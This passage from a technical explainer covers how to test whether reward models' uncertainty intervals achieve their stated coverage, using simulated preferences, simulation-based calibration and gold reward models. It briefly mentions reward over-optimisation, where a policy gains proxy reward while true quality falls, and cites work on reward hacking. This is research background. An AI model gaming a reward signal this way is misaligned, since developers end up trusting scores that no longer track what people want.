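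The tester also has to say which parts of training to repeat. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. A test that reuses one pretrained model for every repetition misses this variation, so intervals could pass it and still be too narrow if they are meant to cover the effect of pretraining.

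*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) names these distinctions for conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out errors to set the size of intervals. It calls coverage marginal when it averages over both training sets and test points, and training-conditional when the training set is fixed. It warns that correct marginal coverage does not ensure correct coverage for a particular training set or test point. In standard conformal prediction with 100 held-out examples and a nominal level of 95%, actual coverage typically varies by about two percentage points from one held-out set to another.

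Test-conditional coverage is a stricter requirement, that the intervals be right 95% of the time at each input separately. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) writes it as

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X) = 1 − α,

where C(X) is the interval for input X and Y is the outcome. This makes sense for outcomes such as labels, which can vary for the same input. The true reward difference does not vary. Once the trained model and the pair are both fixed, the interval either contains it or does not. Conditional coverage of a reward difference therefore has to mean coverage over training sets for that pair, or coverage over a group of similar pairs for one model.

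Even for labels, *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) notes that exact test-conditional coverage is generally impossible to guarantee from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. Testers therefore check coverage within groups. Suppose 90% of the test pairs are ordinary and have 98% coverage, while the other 10% contain unusually long responses and have 68% coverage. Overall coverage is 95%, which matches a 95% target, but nearly a third of the intervals for long responses are wrong. Grouping pairs by interval width is also useful, since the widest intervals could be too wide and the narrowest too narrow.

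### Averaging over a prior

For Bayesian posterior intervals, coverage is an average over the prior. A 95% interval contains the true reward 95% of the time if that reward is itself drawn at random from the prior. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (Hoff, 2022) shows how much coverage at particular true rewards can differ from this average. Suppose the true reward difference is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and we measure it once with noise of variance 1. The posterior mean is half the measurement, the posterior standard deviation is 0.71, and the 95% interval extends 1.39 either side of the mean.

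The posterior interval's coverage is exactly 95% when averaged over the prior, but it varies with the true difference. If the true difference is 0, the interval contains it about 99% of the time. If the true difference is 3, the interval contains it only about 41% of the time, because the posterior mean is 1.5 on average and the interval usually ends below 3. The ordinary interval, 1.96 either side of the measurement, would have 95% coverage in both cases but would be about 40% wider.

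A reward model with a prior on its weights has the same tendency, most strongly where comparisons are scarce. The term cI in H pulls the weights towards zero, so the model will tend to underestimate large reward differences and give intervals that miss them. Hoff makes a similar point about school tests and household radon, where the cases far from the average are likely to matter most. *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu and Hoff, 2016) develops intervals that keep the stated coverage for every group and use the other groups' data only to become narrower. For household radon, these intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones in 77 of 82 Minnesota counties.

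Nobody can repeat the draw of the true human reward function, so a test of purely Bayesian coverage requires simulation. Averaging coverage over many response pairs for one reward function is a partial substitute, and should give about the nominal level if the prior matches the distribution of true reward differences. Even if the average is good, the tester should split the results by the size of the true difference, where that is known. Coverage normally varies across these groups even for a correct posterior, so only the average can count against the Bayesian claim.

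### Covering every response at once

All of these definitions are pointwise, so each interval has its own 5% chance of being wrong. With 100 independent intervals, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Simultaneous coverage requires all the intervals to contain their true values together in 95% of repetitions, which takes a larger multiplier.

For a linear reward, the multiplier comes from a confidence set for the weights. If the estimate θ̂ is normal around the true θ with covariance H⁻¹, then (θ̂ − θ)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ) follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each feature. With 10 features, it is below 18.31 in 95% of training sets. Whenever that holds, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

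|zᵀ(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ √18.31 · √(zᵀH⁻¹z) = 4.28·u for every z.

The multiplier is therefore 4.28 instead of 1.96, which gives simultaneous coverage for all responses and all reward differences. With 1.96, all the intervals would contain their true values at once in under 5% of training sets. The multiplier grows with the number of features. A head with 4,096 features would need a multiplier of about 65, which would make most intervals too wide to be useful.

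If only a short list of responses matters, bootstrapping can give a smaller multiplier. The evaluator resamples the comparisons many times and retrains the reward model on each sample. For each retrained model, the evaluator divides the change in every reward difference by that difference's width and records the largest value. The multiplier is the 95th percentile of these largest values. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses the maximum over pairs in this way to rank a fixed set of items. For 16 differences with independent errors, the multiplier would be about 2.95, and correlated errors usually reduce it. An ensemble of five models is much too small to estimate a 95th percentile.

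### Matching the test to the use

Active learning, which chooses the comparisons to label, needs the width of the interval for a reward difference. Adding the variances of the two rewards would make the pair scored by members A and B look highly uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5, although the members agree exactly on the difference. The relevant coverage is measured across the pool of candidate pairs, with the current model held fixed. If labelling stops once the widths fall below a threshold, the most useful check is coverage among pairs close to that threshold.

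An uncertainty penalty on each response needs centred scores. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) subtracts either k·u or k·u² from the reward, where u is the posterior width for a single response. Suppose two responses have widths of 0.2 and 1.0 after centring. Adding an independent uncertain constant with a spread of 3 to both scores raises the widths to 3.01 and 3.16. With k = 1, the penalty k·u is then only 0.16 larger for the less certain response, instead of 0.8. The penalty k·u² is 0.96 larger with or without the constant, because independent variances add.

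The penalty also depends on only one side of the interval. It protects against overestimated rewards, so a tester should count separately how often the true reward falls below the lower limit. A 95% interval that misses only in this direction is worse for this purpose than one whose misses are evenly split between the two sides. The test should use responses from the policy that will be trained, compared with other responses to the same prompt. Pointwise coverage over those responses is not enough if the system then picks the highest-scoring one. *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026), which chooses among candidate rules for assigning people to groups, builds simultaneous intervals over all the candidates, so that they also cover whichever one it selects.

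Theoretical guarantees for cautious policies usually need simultaneous coverage over training sets, since the proofs assume that the true weights lie inside the confidence set. Liu, Lu and Sun show that the lowest reward of a response over their confidence set has the same formula as an ordinary lower confidence limit, but with a different α, which in the proof depends on the number of parameters. With three reward features, the simultaneous multiplier is 2.80, so the 95% guarantee does not apply to an implementation that uses the familiar 1.96. A coverage test for such a set needs many training sets and should count a repetition as a failure if the set misses the true weights, regardless of how many individual rewards the intervals contain.

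## Checking a method on simulated preferences

The cheapest coverage test needs no language model or annotators. The tester makes up a reward function, simulates people who choose according to it, and counts how often a method's intervals contain the made-up rewards. This test should come first because it satisfies the method's assumptions exactly, both about the form of the reward and about how people choose. If the intervals miss too often even here, there is little point in testing the method on a large reward model. A linear reward model with a few features usually takes well under a second to fit, so the tester can run thousands of repetitions.

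### Repeated sampling

For frequentist coverage, the steps are:

1. Fix the true weights θ, so that the reward of a response with features z is θᵀz, and choose some test pairs.
2. Draw n pairs of responses and simulate a label for each, preferring the first response with probability σ(θᵀ(z − z′)).
3. Fit the reward model from scratch and compute an interval for the reward difference of each test pair.
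4. Record whether each interval contains the true difference, and how wide it is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then report the coverage and the average width for each test pair.

Step 3 should include any tuning that a developer would do in practice, such as choosing the penalty on the weights.

Results should include the average interval width alongside the coverage rate, to show how sharp the intervals are. In *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) compared two methods on simulated house prices. They fitted a random forest to real prices, treated its predictions as the truth, and simulated new prices around them 100 times. One method trained an ensemble on resampled data, and the other randomly switched off parts of a single network and measured how much its predictions varied. The ensemble's 80% intervals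 were too narrow, with an average width of 0.38, and the other method's were too wide, with an average width of 0.88.

Coverage also has to be computed separately for each test pair. In another simulation by Sluijterman and colleagues, 80% intervals for new noisy observations had about the right coverage every time. But the intervals for the true function contained it in every repetition at some inputs and almost never at others. The noise was so much larger than the error in the fitted function that nobody could have seen the problem from the observations. They therefore summarise the results by the average squared gap between each input's coverage and the nominal level, so that errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) applied the same test to neural ensembles, using 100 new data sets and training new ensembles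 for each.

The number of repetitions limits what a simulation can detect. With N repetitions and coverage C, the standard error of the estimated rate is

√(C(1 − C)/N).

When true coverage is 95%, an estimate from 100 repetitions has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* calculates that reducing this to half a point takes 1,900 repetitions. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) reports coverage close to 95% for its preference model, with intervals that narrow as the data grow, but it uses only 100 repetitions per setting. A method with true coverage of 90% would show coverage of 91% or higher in about 45% of such tests, and 91% is within two standard errors of 95%. The agreement across several settings makes the result more convincing than any single rate.

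The simulation should use several values of n, because the same bias lowers coverage more as n grows. If an estimate is 0.1 too high on average and its standard error is 0.2, its 95% intervals have 92% coverage. With four times as much data and the same bias, the standard error falls to 0.1 and coverage to 83%. With 16 times as much, coverage is 48%. To separate the effect of bias from that of intervals of the wrong width, *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* proposes also counting how often the intervals contain the average estimate instead of the true value.

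The tester should also count the runs where fitting fails. With many features and few comparisons, some set of weights can easily predict every simulated label correctly, and the best-fitting weights are then infinite unless the model penalises large ones. If the tester drops those runs, the reported coverage applies only to data sets where the fit succeeded.

### Liu, Lu and Sun's coverage results

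Liu, Lu and Sun ran this kind of test on their reward model, which allows annotators to differ in reliability. In their simulation, a prompt is a random number s, a response is a random number a, and the true reward is

r(s, a) = s²a/4 + a²s/2 + as/3.

Each simulated annotator has a characteristic x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and multiplies reward differences by x + x²/3 + x³/2 before choosing. The multiplier is 1.83 for x = 1 and −1.17 for x = −1. It always has the same sign as x, so about half of the annotators tend to pick the worse response. The method takes each x as input but has to estimate the coefficients of x² and x³ along with the three reward weights.

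They used 200, 400 and 600 comparisons, with 2,000 trials and a nominal coverage of 95%. The table gives their coverage rates and average interval widths for the reward at four points, together with the true reward from the formula above.

| Point (s, a) | True reward | Coverage, n = 200 | Coverage, n = 400 | Coverage, n = 600 | Width, n = 200 | Width, n = 400 | Width, n = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
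| (1/2, 1/4) | 0.07 | 0.943 | 0.923 | 0.951 | 0.419 | 0.275 | 0.224 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0.18 | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.953 | 0.770 | 0.511 | 0.417 |
| (1, 1/4) | 0.18 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.949 | 0.904 | 0.596 | 0.488 |
| (1, 1/2) | 0.42 | 0.917 | 0.923 | 0.953 | 1.688 | 1.125 | 0.921 |

Liu, Lu and Sun write that these rates align well with the nominal level. That is true at n = 600, where all four are within one standard error of 95%. At n = 400, all four are more than five standard errors too low, and the intervals miss nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. With 2,000 trials, the standard error is about 0.005 at 95% coverage and 0.006 at 92%. The four points probably share the same fitted models, so they are not independent evidence, but the shortfall at any one of them at n = 400 would be convincing alone.

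The standard errors printed beside these rates range from 0.001 to 0.007, and several are too small. A rate near 92% based on 2,000 independent yes-or-no results cannot have a standard error of 0.001. The printed errors may measure something else, but taken at face value, they would make the shortfall at n = 400 look even more significant.

Some undercoverage in small samples is unsurprising, since the theory behind the intervals is exact only as n grows. However, the intervals for individual parameters had average coverage of 0.948 at n = 400, very close to the nominal level. A reward combines three weights, so the width of its interval also depends on how the errors in those weights are correlated. Poor estimates of these correlations are one possible explanation for the undercoverage of the reward intervals.

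The interval widths shrink by a factor of about 1.8 between n = 200 and n = 600, close to the √3 ≈ 1.73 that theory predicts for large samples. Even at n = 600, though, the average half-width is larger than the absolute value of the true reward at each of the four points, so intervals with correct coverage can still be too wide to determine even the sign of a reward.

### Why the real-data intervals are harder to check

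Liu, Lu and Sun also fitted their method to 42,306 real comparisons, using 2,048 features from a pretrained language model. They computed intervals for reward differences between answers from two chatbots. For a pair of film reviews the interval was −1.14 to 1.18, which they counted as a tie, and for a pair of cocktail recipes it was 0.38 to 2.71, which they counted as a win. The steps above can't measure coverage here, because nobody knows the true reward difference for either pair and there is only one set of human labels.

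The simulation gives only weak support for these intervals. At n = 200 it had 67 comparisons per reward feature, and coverage was already too low at three of the four points. Training on 80% of the real data leaves about 17 comparisons per feature. The proofs assume that the number of features stays fixed while the data grow, which describes this case poorly.

A tester could still check the method at the real scale by borrowing the approach that Sluijterman and colleagues used for house prices. The tester would keep the real prompts, responses and annotator characteristics, treat the fitted weights as the truth, and simulate new labels many times. They could then refit the model to each set of labels and compare its intervals with the known reward differences. Good coverage would not validate the original intervals, because real annotators may not choose in the way the model assumes, but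 poor coverage would be a strong reason to distrust them.

### Simulation-based calibration

Repeated sampling with one fixed truth can make a correct Bayesian method look wrong, as in Hoff's example of a large true difference. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test that draws a new truth from the prior each time. For a reward model, it works like this:

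1. Draw true weights θ from the prior.
2. Simulate a set of labels from the Bradley-Terry model with those weights.
3. Compute the posterior from the labels and draw, say, 99 sets of weights from it.
4. Compute the reward difference of a test pair under the true weights and under each of the 99 draws, and count how many draws give a smaller difference than the truth. This count, from 0 to 99, is the rank of the truth.
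5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the computation is correct, the histogram should be flat. Given the simulated labels, the true weights are a random draw from the posterior, so the truth is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. A flat histogram implies correct coverage at every nominal level, on average over the prior. For example, the interval from the fifth-lowest draw to the fifth-highest contains the truth whenever the rank is between 5 and 94, which should happen 90% of the time.

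Even when ranks are uniformly distributed, their histogram has random bumps. With 2,000 repetitions and 100 possible ranks, each rank should occur about 20 times, but counts from 10 to 32 are unremarkable. Talts and colleagues suggest grouping neighbouring ranks when there are few repetitions, so that each bar has an expected count of about 20.

### Reading the rank histogram

If the histogram isn't flat, its shape indicates what is wrong. The table shows how often the rank would fall in different parts of the range if the posterior were normal.

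| Computed posterior | Shape of histogram | Lowest tenth of ranks | Middle fifth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flat | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Half the correct width | U-shaped | 26% | 10% | 26% |
| Twice the correct width | Humped | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% |
| Correct width, but centred half a standard deviation too high | Sloping down to the right | 22% | 18% | 4% |

If the posterior is too narrow, the true value often falls above or below nearly all of the draws, so the ranks pile up at both ends. If it is too wide, the true value usually falls near the middle of the draws, so the ranks cluster in the middle. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) interprets both shapes the same way. A sloped histogram means the posterior is off-centre. If the draws are too high, few of them fall below the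 true value, so low ranks are too common and the histogram slopes down. If they are too low, it slopes up.

*RewardUQ*'s shortcut of omitting the factors w would produce roughly the second row when comparisons are evenly matched, so it should give a clearly U-shaped rank histogram in simulation-based calibration.

A U-shaped rank histogram can have other causes. Talts and colleagues produced one with accurate computation by drawing true regression slopes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10 and fitting a model whose prior had standard deviation 1. Many sampling algorithms produce correlated posterior draws, which also pile up ranks at the ends. The usual remedy is to keep only draws spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent, such as every tenth.

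Some errors are too small to see in a histogram. Talts and colleagues tested a relative of the Laplace approximation on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, with 1,000 repetitions. Every bar of the histogram was within the expected range, but a plot of the cumulative distribution showed slightly too many low ranks. They attribute the error to areas with few or no positive cases, where the data contain little information. A reward model's uncertainty estimates might have similar errors where one kind of answer wins almost every comparison.

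### Which quantities to rank

A method can pass this check for every individual weight and still give wrong intervals for reward differences. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) constructed a posterior for two parameters that had the right width for each but ignored the correlation of 0.8 between them. The rank histograms for the separate parameters were flat, but those for their sum and difference soon showed the error. With equal variances, this error makes the interval for the difference 2.2 times too wide. Some Bayesian reward models ignore correlations between weights to save memory, so testers should always rank reward differences as well as weights.

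Even the histograms for reward differences can miss a method that ignores the labels. If the computed posterior is just the prior, the truth and the draws come from the same distribution, so the ranks are uniform. The intervals also have correct average coverage, but they don't narrow as labels are added. Modrák and colleagues detect this by also ranking the likelihood, which is the probability that each set of weights assigns to the simulated labels. The true weights usually explain the labels better than random draws from the prior, so their rank is too often high. In their example, a handful of simulations was enough to reveal the problem. But when the method ignored only one of 20 data points, the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations.

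### The prior and the label model

Simulation-based calibration checks the computation, but it does not check whether the prior or the label model is realistic, because the simulated data come from both. A reward model with an absurd prior passes if the tester draws the true weights from that prior. Real annotators may also differ widely in reliability, but labels simulated from the Bradley-Terry model don't include those differences. A tester can study this mismatch by simulating annotators of mixed reliability and fitting the ordinary model. The histogram then shows how much the mismatch affects calibration, although a failure no longer implies a mistake in the code.

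A very wide prior also makes the simulated data unrealistic. With c = 0.01, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 10. If two responses have feature vectors a distance of 1 apart, there is then about a three-quarters chance that simulated annotators would agree on the better one more than 95% of the time. Human annotators agree far less often, so a flat histogram would mostly reflect how the method handles nearly noiseless labels.

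Modrák and colleagues point out that the ranks should stay uniform within any subset of simulations chosen using only the data. A tester could therefore keep only the simulated data sets that resemble real ones, for example those where the fitted model predicts about 70% of held-out labels. Using the true weights to select data sets would distort the ranks even for a correct posterior. With c = 0.01, few data sets would qualify, so it would be more practical to simulate from a narrower prior and fit the model with that same prior.

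## Running a coverage test against a gold reward model

A gold reward model, like the oracle in Gleave and Irving's experiment, allows a more realistic coverage test than a simulation with an invented linear reward. Coverage in such a simulation is a poor guide to how a fine-tuned language model will behave on real text. The tester treats the gold model's scores as the true rewards, trains proxy reward models on its labels, and counts how often the proxies' intervals contain the gold reward.

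### How researchers have used gold models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this set-up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) because their experiment would have needed too many human labels. They were studying over-optimisation, where a policy keeps gaining reward from the proxy while its true quality falls. Their gold model came from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. It had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held out 10% for validation, then tracked the gold reward as a policy optimised the proxy. Work on over-optimisation still builds on this experiment, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats it as its closest predecessor.

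Coste and colleagues rebuilt the set-up with public models. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used the set-up to study which comparisons to label.

| Study | Gold model | Proxies | Labels | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6 billion parameters | 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Always favour the higher gold reward | Gold reward during optimisation |
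| Coste and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Ensembles of five, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each | Favour the higher gold reward, with 25% flipped in some runs | Gold reward during optimisation |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Built on Gemini Pro | Ten small heads on Gemini Nano | Drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities | Win rate against the starting model |
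| Asghari and colleagues | Built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 small heads on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model | Drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities | Win rate against the starting model |

No published study, including Gleave and Irving's, appears to have counted how often a reward model's intervals contain the gold reward. Dwaracherla and colleagues plotted an interval of two standard deviations around the predicted preference probability for a single pair of responses, whose gold probability was 57.5%. The upper end of the interval stayed above 50% even when the prediction fell below 50%, which is encouraging, but one pair isn't enough to estimate a coverage rate. Pan and colleagues prove that their 90% intervals cover the ratings in a dataset, under some assumptions. Their results table reports prediction errors on the half of the responses with the lowest uncertainty, so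 it doesn't show whether the intervals reached 90% coverage.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) applied this kind of test to ensembles that predict how a robot will move. In the released model, the error was 8.3 times as large as the members' disagreement, even for predictions one step ahead. Intervals of one standard deviation either side of the prediction had 16% coverage, compared with 68% for correct normal intervals.

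### The procedure

1. Choose a gold reward model and fix the scale of its scores.
2. Collect pairs of responses for training. Label each pair at random, preferring the first response with probability σ(g − g′), where g and g′ are the gold rewards.
3. Train the proxies on these labels as a developer would, including any tuning, without access to the gold rewards.
4. Take test pairs from new prompts. For each, compute the proxies' reward difference d, its width u and the gold difference g − g′.
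5. Compute z = (d − (g − g′)) / u for each pair. The interval contains the gold difference if |z| is no larger than the multiplier, which is 1.96 for a normal 95% interval.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with fresh training pairs, labels and random seeds.
7. Compute coverage at several nominal levels, and separately for different types of prompt and different interval widths.

Step 2 draws labels at random, whereas Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They had tried random labels but got noisier results. A coverage test needs that noise because the widths are supposed to reflect it. If the gold difference is 0.4, random labels favour the better response 60% of the time, and a proxy can learn the value 0.4 from them, while labels that favour it every time correspond to an infinite difference.

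Flipping a fixed share of the labels, as Coste and colleagues did, doesn't solve this. With 25% flipped, the better response wins 75% of the time whether the gold difference is 0.4 or 4. A proxy that learned these labels perfectly would wrongly estimate a Bradley-Terry difference of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for both pairs.

The scale of the gold scores determines how noisy the labels are. In the simulator that Dwaracherla and colleagues built, two labels for the same pair would agree about 62% of the time on average, near the bottom of the 60 to 75% range for human annotators. Larger score differences would make the labels too consistent. If a typical gold difference were 3, two labels would agree 91% of the time. Halving every gold score before drawing the labels would reduce this to 70%, and the halved scores would then be the true rewards for the test.

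The proxies' scores need no adjustment. Arbitrary constants cancel in reward differences, and labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model already put those differences in the gold model's unit. Gao and colleagues had to rescale their proxies because their labels didn't show how far apart two gold rewards were. They chose the scale that best fitted the gold model's own probabilities on a validation set. Doing this in a coverage test would use information that developers don't have and remove scale errors that the test should count. If rescaling is part of the method under test, the tester should fit the factor on held-out comparisons with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, keep these separate from the test pairs, and multiply both the scores and the interval widths by that factor.

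Fitting the scale on the test pairs can distort results badly. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) computes its expected calibration error after scaling all reward differences so that the largest one in the test set is 4.60, which corresponds to 99% confidence. If one odd pair had a difference of 9.2 and the next largest were 4.6, that pair would cause all the other differences to be halved.

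The test also needs enough training data for the proxies to learn something. Gao and colleagues found that proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. As in a simulation, several larger amounts are worth testing, because a proxy too small to reproduce the gold rewards will be biased. With ten label sets and five ensemble members, each amount requires 50 training runs. These runs take little compute if the proxies are small heads on a frozen network, but the result would not apply to ensembles whose members are fine-tuned in full.

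### The sampling error of a coverage rate

Suppose that 95% intervals contain the gold difference for 1,480 of 2,000 test pairs. Coverage is 74%, and if the pairs are independent its standard error is

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 2,000) = 0.0098,

or about one percentage point. About 1,900 hits would be expected from correct intervals, so chance can't explain the shortfall.

Test pairs are often not independent. A convenient way to get 2,000 pairs is to generate five responses to each of 200 prompts and compare all ten pairs for each prompt. Each response then appears in four pairs, and if the proxies badly overrate it, their intervals will probably miss in several of them. Survey statisticians correct for this with the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ for m observations per group with correlation ρ. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the same formula to calculate how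 many independent judges a panel of similar judges is equivalent to. With ten pairs per prompt and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 2,000 pairs are equivalent to about 540 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 1.9 points.

The tester doesn't need to know ρ, because resampling whole prompts accounts for it:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
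2. Take all ten pairs for each prompt drawn, and include them twice if the prompt appears twice.
3. Compute coverage over the resulting 2,000 pairs.
4. Repeat 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the 2,000 rates is the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95% interval for coverage.

Resampling individual pairs would give a standard error of one percentage point no matter how strongly the pairs were related. When every prompt has the same number of pairs, a shortcut is to compute coverage for each prompt and divide the standard deviation of those 200 rates by √200. A standard deviation of 0.27 gives 1.9 percentage points, as above.

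Resampling prompts holds the trained proxies fixed, so it leaves out variation from the training labels. Suppose five label sets give coverage of 74%, 71%, 78%, 69% and 75%. The average is 73.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points and a standard error of 1.6. The standard deviation estimates how much coverage varies from one ensemble to the next, so it is the relevant figure for a developer who will train only one. The standard error measures uncertainty in the method's average coverage on these prompts. To account for the choice of prompts as well, the tester can resample label sets and prompts together.

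Some tests give only one hit or miss per training run, such as a test of coverage for one particular pair, so a handful of runs can expose only large errors. *Accelerating Quantum Materials Characterization* (2026) checked 90% Laplace intervals for three physical parameters in ten runs with different random seeds. The intervals contained the true values in 3, 7 and 1 of the ten runs, and it reports a standard error of about 14 points for the first rate. If true coverage were 90%, three or fewer hits would occur about once in 100,000 such tests, so the first and third parameters clearly fail. Seven or fewer would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence against the second isn't strong.

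### Coverage curves

Testing coverage only at 95% can miss serious errors, so the tester should plot coverage against the nominal level from 50% to 99%. This requires no more training, because the tester can compare the same z values with a different multiplier for each level. For normal intervals, the multipliers are 0.67 at 50%, 1.28 at 80%, 1.64 at 90%, 1.96 at 95% and 2.58 at 99%. The table shows the expected coverage in three hypothetical cases with normal errors.

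| Nominal level | Every width is half the right size | 80% of widths are twice the right size, 20% are a third of it | Five-member ensemble, with the gold reward distributed like a sixth member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 69% | 43% |
| 80% | 48% | 86% | 69% |
| 90% | 59% | 88% | 79% |
| 95% | 67% | 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 80% | 92% | 92% |

In the first case the curve is too low throughout. In the second it is too high at low nominal levels and too low at high ones, so a test at about 88% would find nothing wrong. The problem is clearest at 99%, where 8% of the intervals miss instead of 1%. Those misses come almost entirely from pairs whose intervals are a third of the right width, and they include the largest errors relative to interval width. The last column shows that having few ensemble members can alone cause undercoverage at every level.

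Splitting the pairs by interval width shows where the misses occur. Suppose the tester sorts the 2,000 pairs by width into four groups of 500, and the intervals contain the gold difference for 300, 355, 395 and 430 pairs, from the narrowest group to the widest. The total is still 1,480, but coverage rises from 60% in the narrowest group to 86% in the widest. If every width were too small by the same factor, coverage would be about the same in each group. Here the errors are largest relative to the widths in the narrowest group, which contains the pairs a developer would be most inclined to trust.

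Comparing coverage across prompt types, such as coding, advice and summarisation, takes more data than it appears to. If 200 prompts are divided equally among five types, each type has 400 pairs but only 40 prompts. At the design effect of 3.7, the standard error of each type's coverage is about 4 points, so two types have to differ by about 12 points before the difference is convincing. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about six times as many prompts.

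### Small ensembles

With few members, even an ideal ensemble gives intervals that are too narrow if the tester uses normal multipliers. Suppose the gold difference for a pair behaves like one more draw from the normal distribution that produced the K members' differences. The average of the members varies around the centre of that distribution with variance σ²/K, and the gold difference varies around it with variance σ². The distance between them therefore has variance σ²(1 + 1/K). The tester must also estimate σ from the same K members, which replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The correct 95% interval is

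mean ± t · √(1 + 1/K) · spread,

where the spread is the standard deviation across members. For five members, t is 2.776 and the multiplier is 2.776 × 1.095 = 3.04.

An interval can also run from the lowest ensemble member to the highest. If the differences predicted by five members and the gold difference are six draws from the same distribution, the gold difference is equally likely to have any rank. It lies outside the range only if it is the highest or the lowest, so the range contains it 4 times in 6, or 67%. With K members the rate is (K − 1)/(K + 1), so 95% coverage requires 39 members.

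| Members | Coverage of the members' range | Coverage of mean ± 2 spreads | Spreads needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 77% | 4.97 |
| 5 | 67% | 86% | 3.04 |
| 10 | 82% | 91% | 2.37 |
| 20 | 90% | 93% | 2.14 |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 1.99 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by K − 1. Coste and colleagues divide by K in their variance penalty. With five members, dividing by K makes the spread 11% smaller, so "mean ± 2 spreads" covers about 82% instead of 86%, and 95% coverage requires a larger multiplier, 3.40.

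Low coverage can come partly from having few ensemble members. Suppose the intervals with 74% coverage came from five members and a multiplier of 1.96. In the ideal case, where the gold difference is just another draw from the same distribution as the members' predictions, these intervals would have reached only 85% coverage. The small number of members therefore accounts for about half of the 21-point shortfall from 95%. Ignoring ensemble size, one would conclude that errors are 1.7 times as large as the widths imply. Allowing for it, they are about 1.4 times as large as in the ideal case.

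The remaining shortfall probably comes from errors that the members share. Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a shared part, with variance C, and an independent part, with variance V. The average of five judges then has an error variance of C + V/5, but their disagreement reflects only V. Treating the gold difference as one more draw is equivalent to assuming that C = V, since both give a variance of 1.2V. Coverage of 74% would imply that C is about twice V. Shared error is likely when all members train on the same labels, because noise in those labels shifts all their predictions in the same way.

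If the members shared no error, the much narrower interval mean ± t · spread/√K would be enough. For five members, that is the mean ± 1.24 spreads. *IRPM* (2026) uses this interval for small groups of sampled scores and calls it a practical heuristic, without a strict guarantee of coverage. The interval is for the mean of the distribution the scores come from. If the gold difference were another draw from that distribution, the interval would contain it only 68% of the time.

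### The gold model may be too similar to the proxies

A method could pass this test and still have poor coverage of human preferences, because the gold model and the proxies are usually transformers pretrained on similar text and trained with the same loss. The labels also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the proxies assume. Gao and colleagues list as a limitation of their work that the synthetic setting might not match real ones, because reward models are substantially correlated.

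The test can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxies. Suppose people would give a padded answer a reward of 1, but the gold model and every proxy give it about 3. The intervals will contain 3, and the test will record a hit. Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this for panels of judges. Adding any function of the response to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. Using a separate reward model as the reference helps only if its errors differ from the proxies' errors.

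The gold model may be harder to learn than human preferences in one respect. It has billions of parameters and quirks that people don't have, which a proxy with 44 million parameters may be unable to reproduce. Some undercoverage could come from these quirks, so a failed test isn't conclusive either, but it is a good reason to distrust the interval widths until a test with a different gold model gives a better result.

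### Planting mismatches

The tester can make the test harder by breaking the assumptions that favour the proxies, most simply by using a gold model with a different architecture and different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best responses and then scored them with others. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the first gave these responses higher rewards than models from other runs did. A gold model that shares its pretraining with the proxies would therefore probably share some of their errors.

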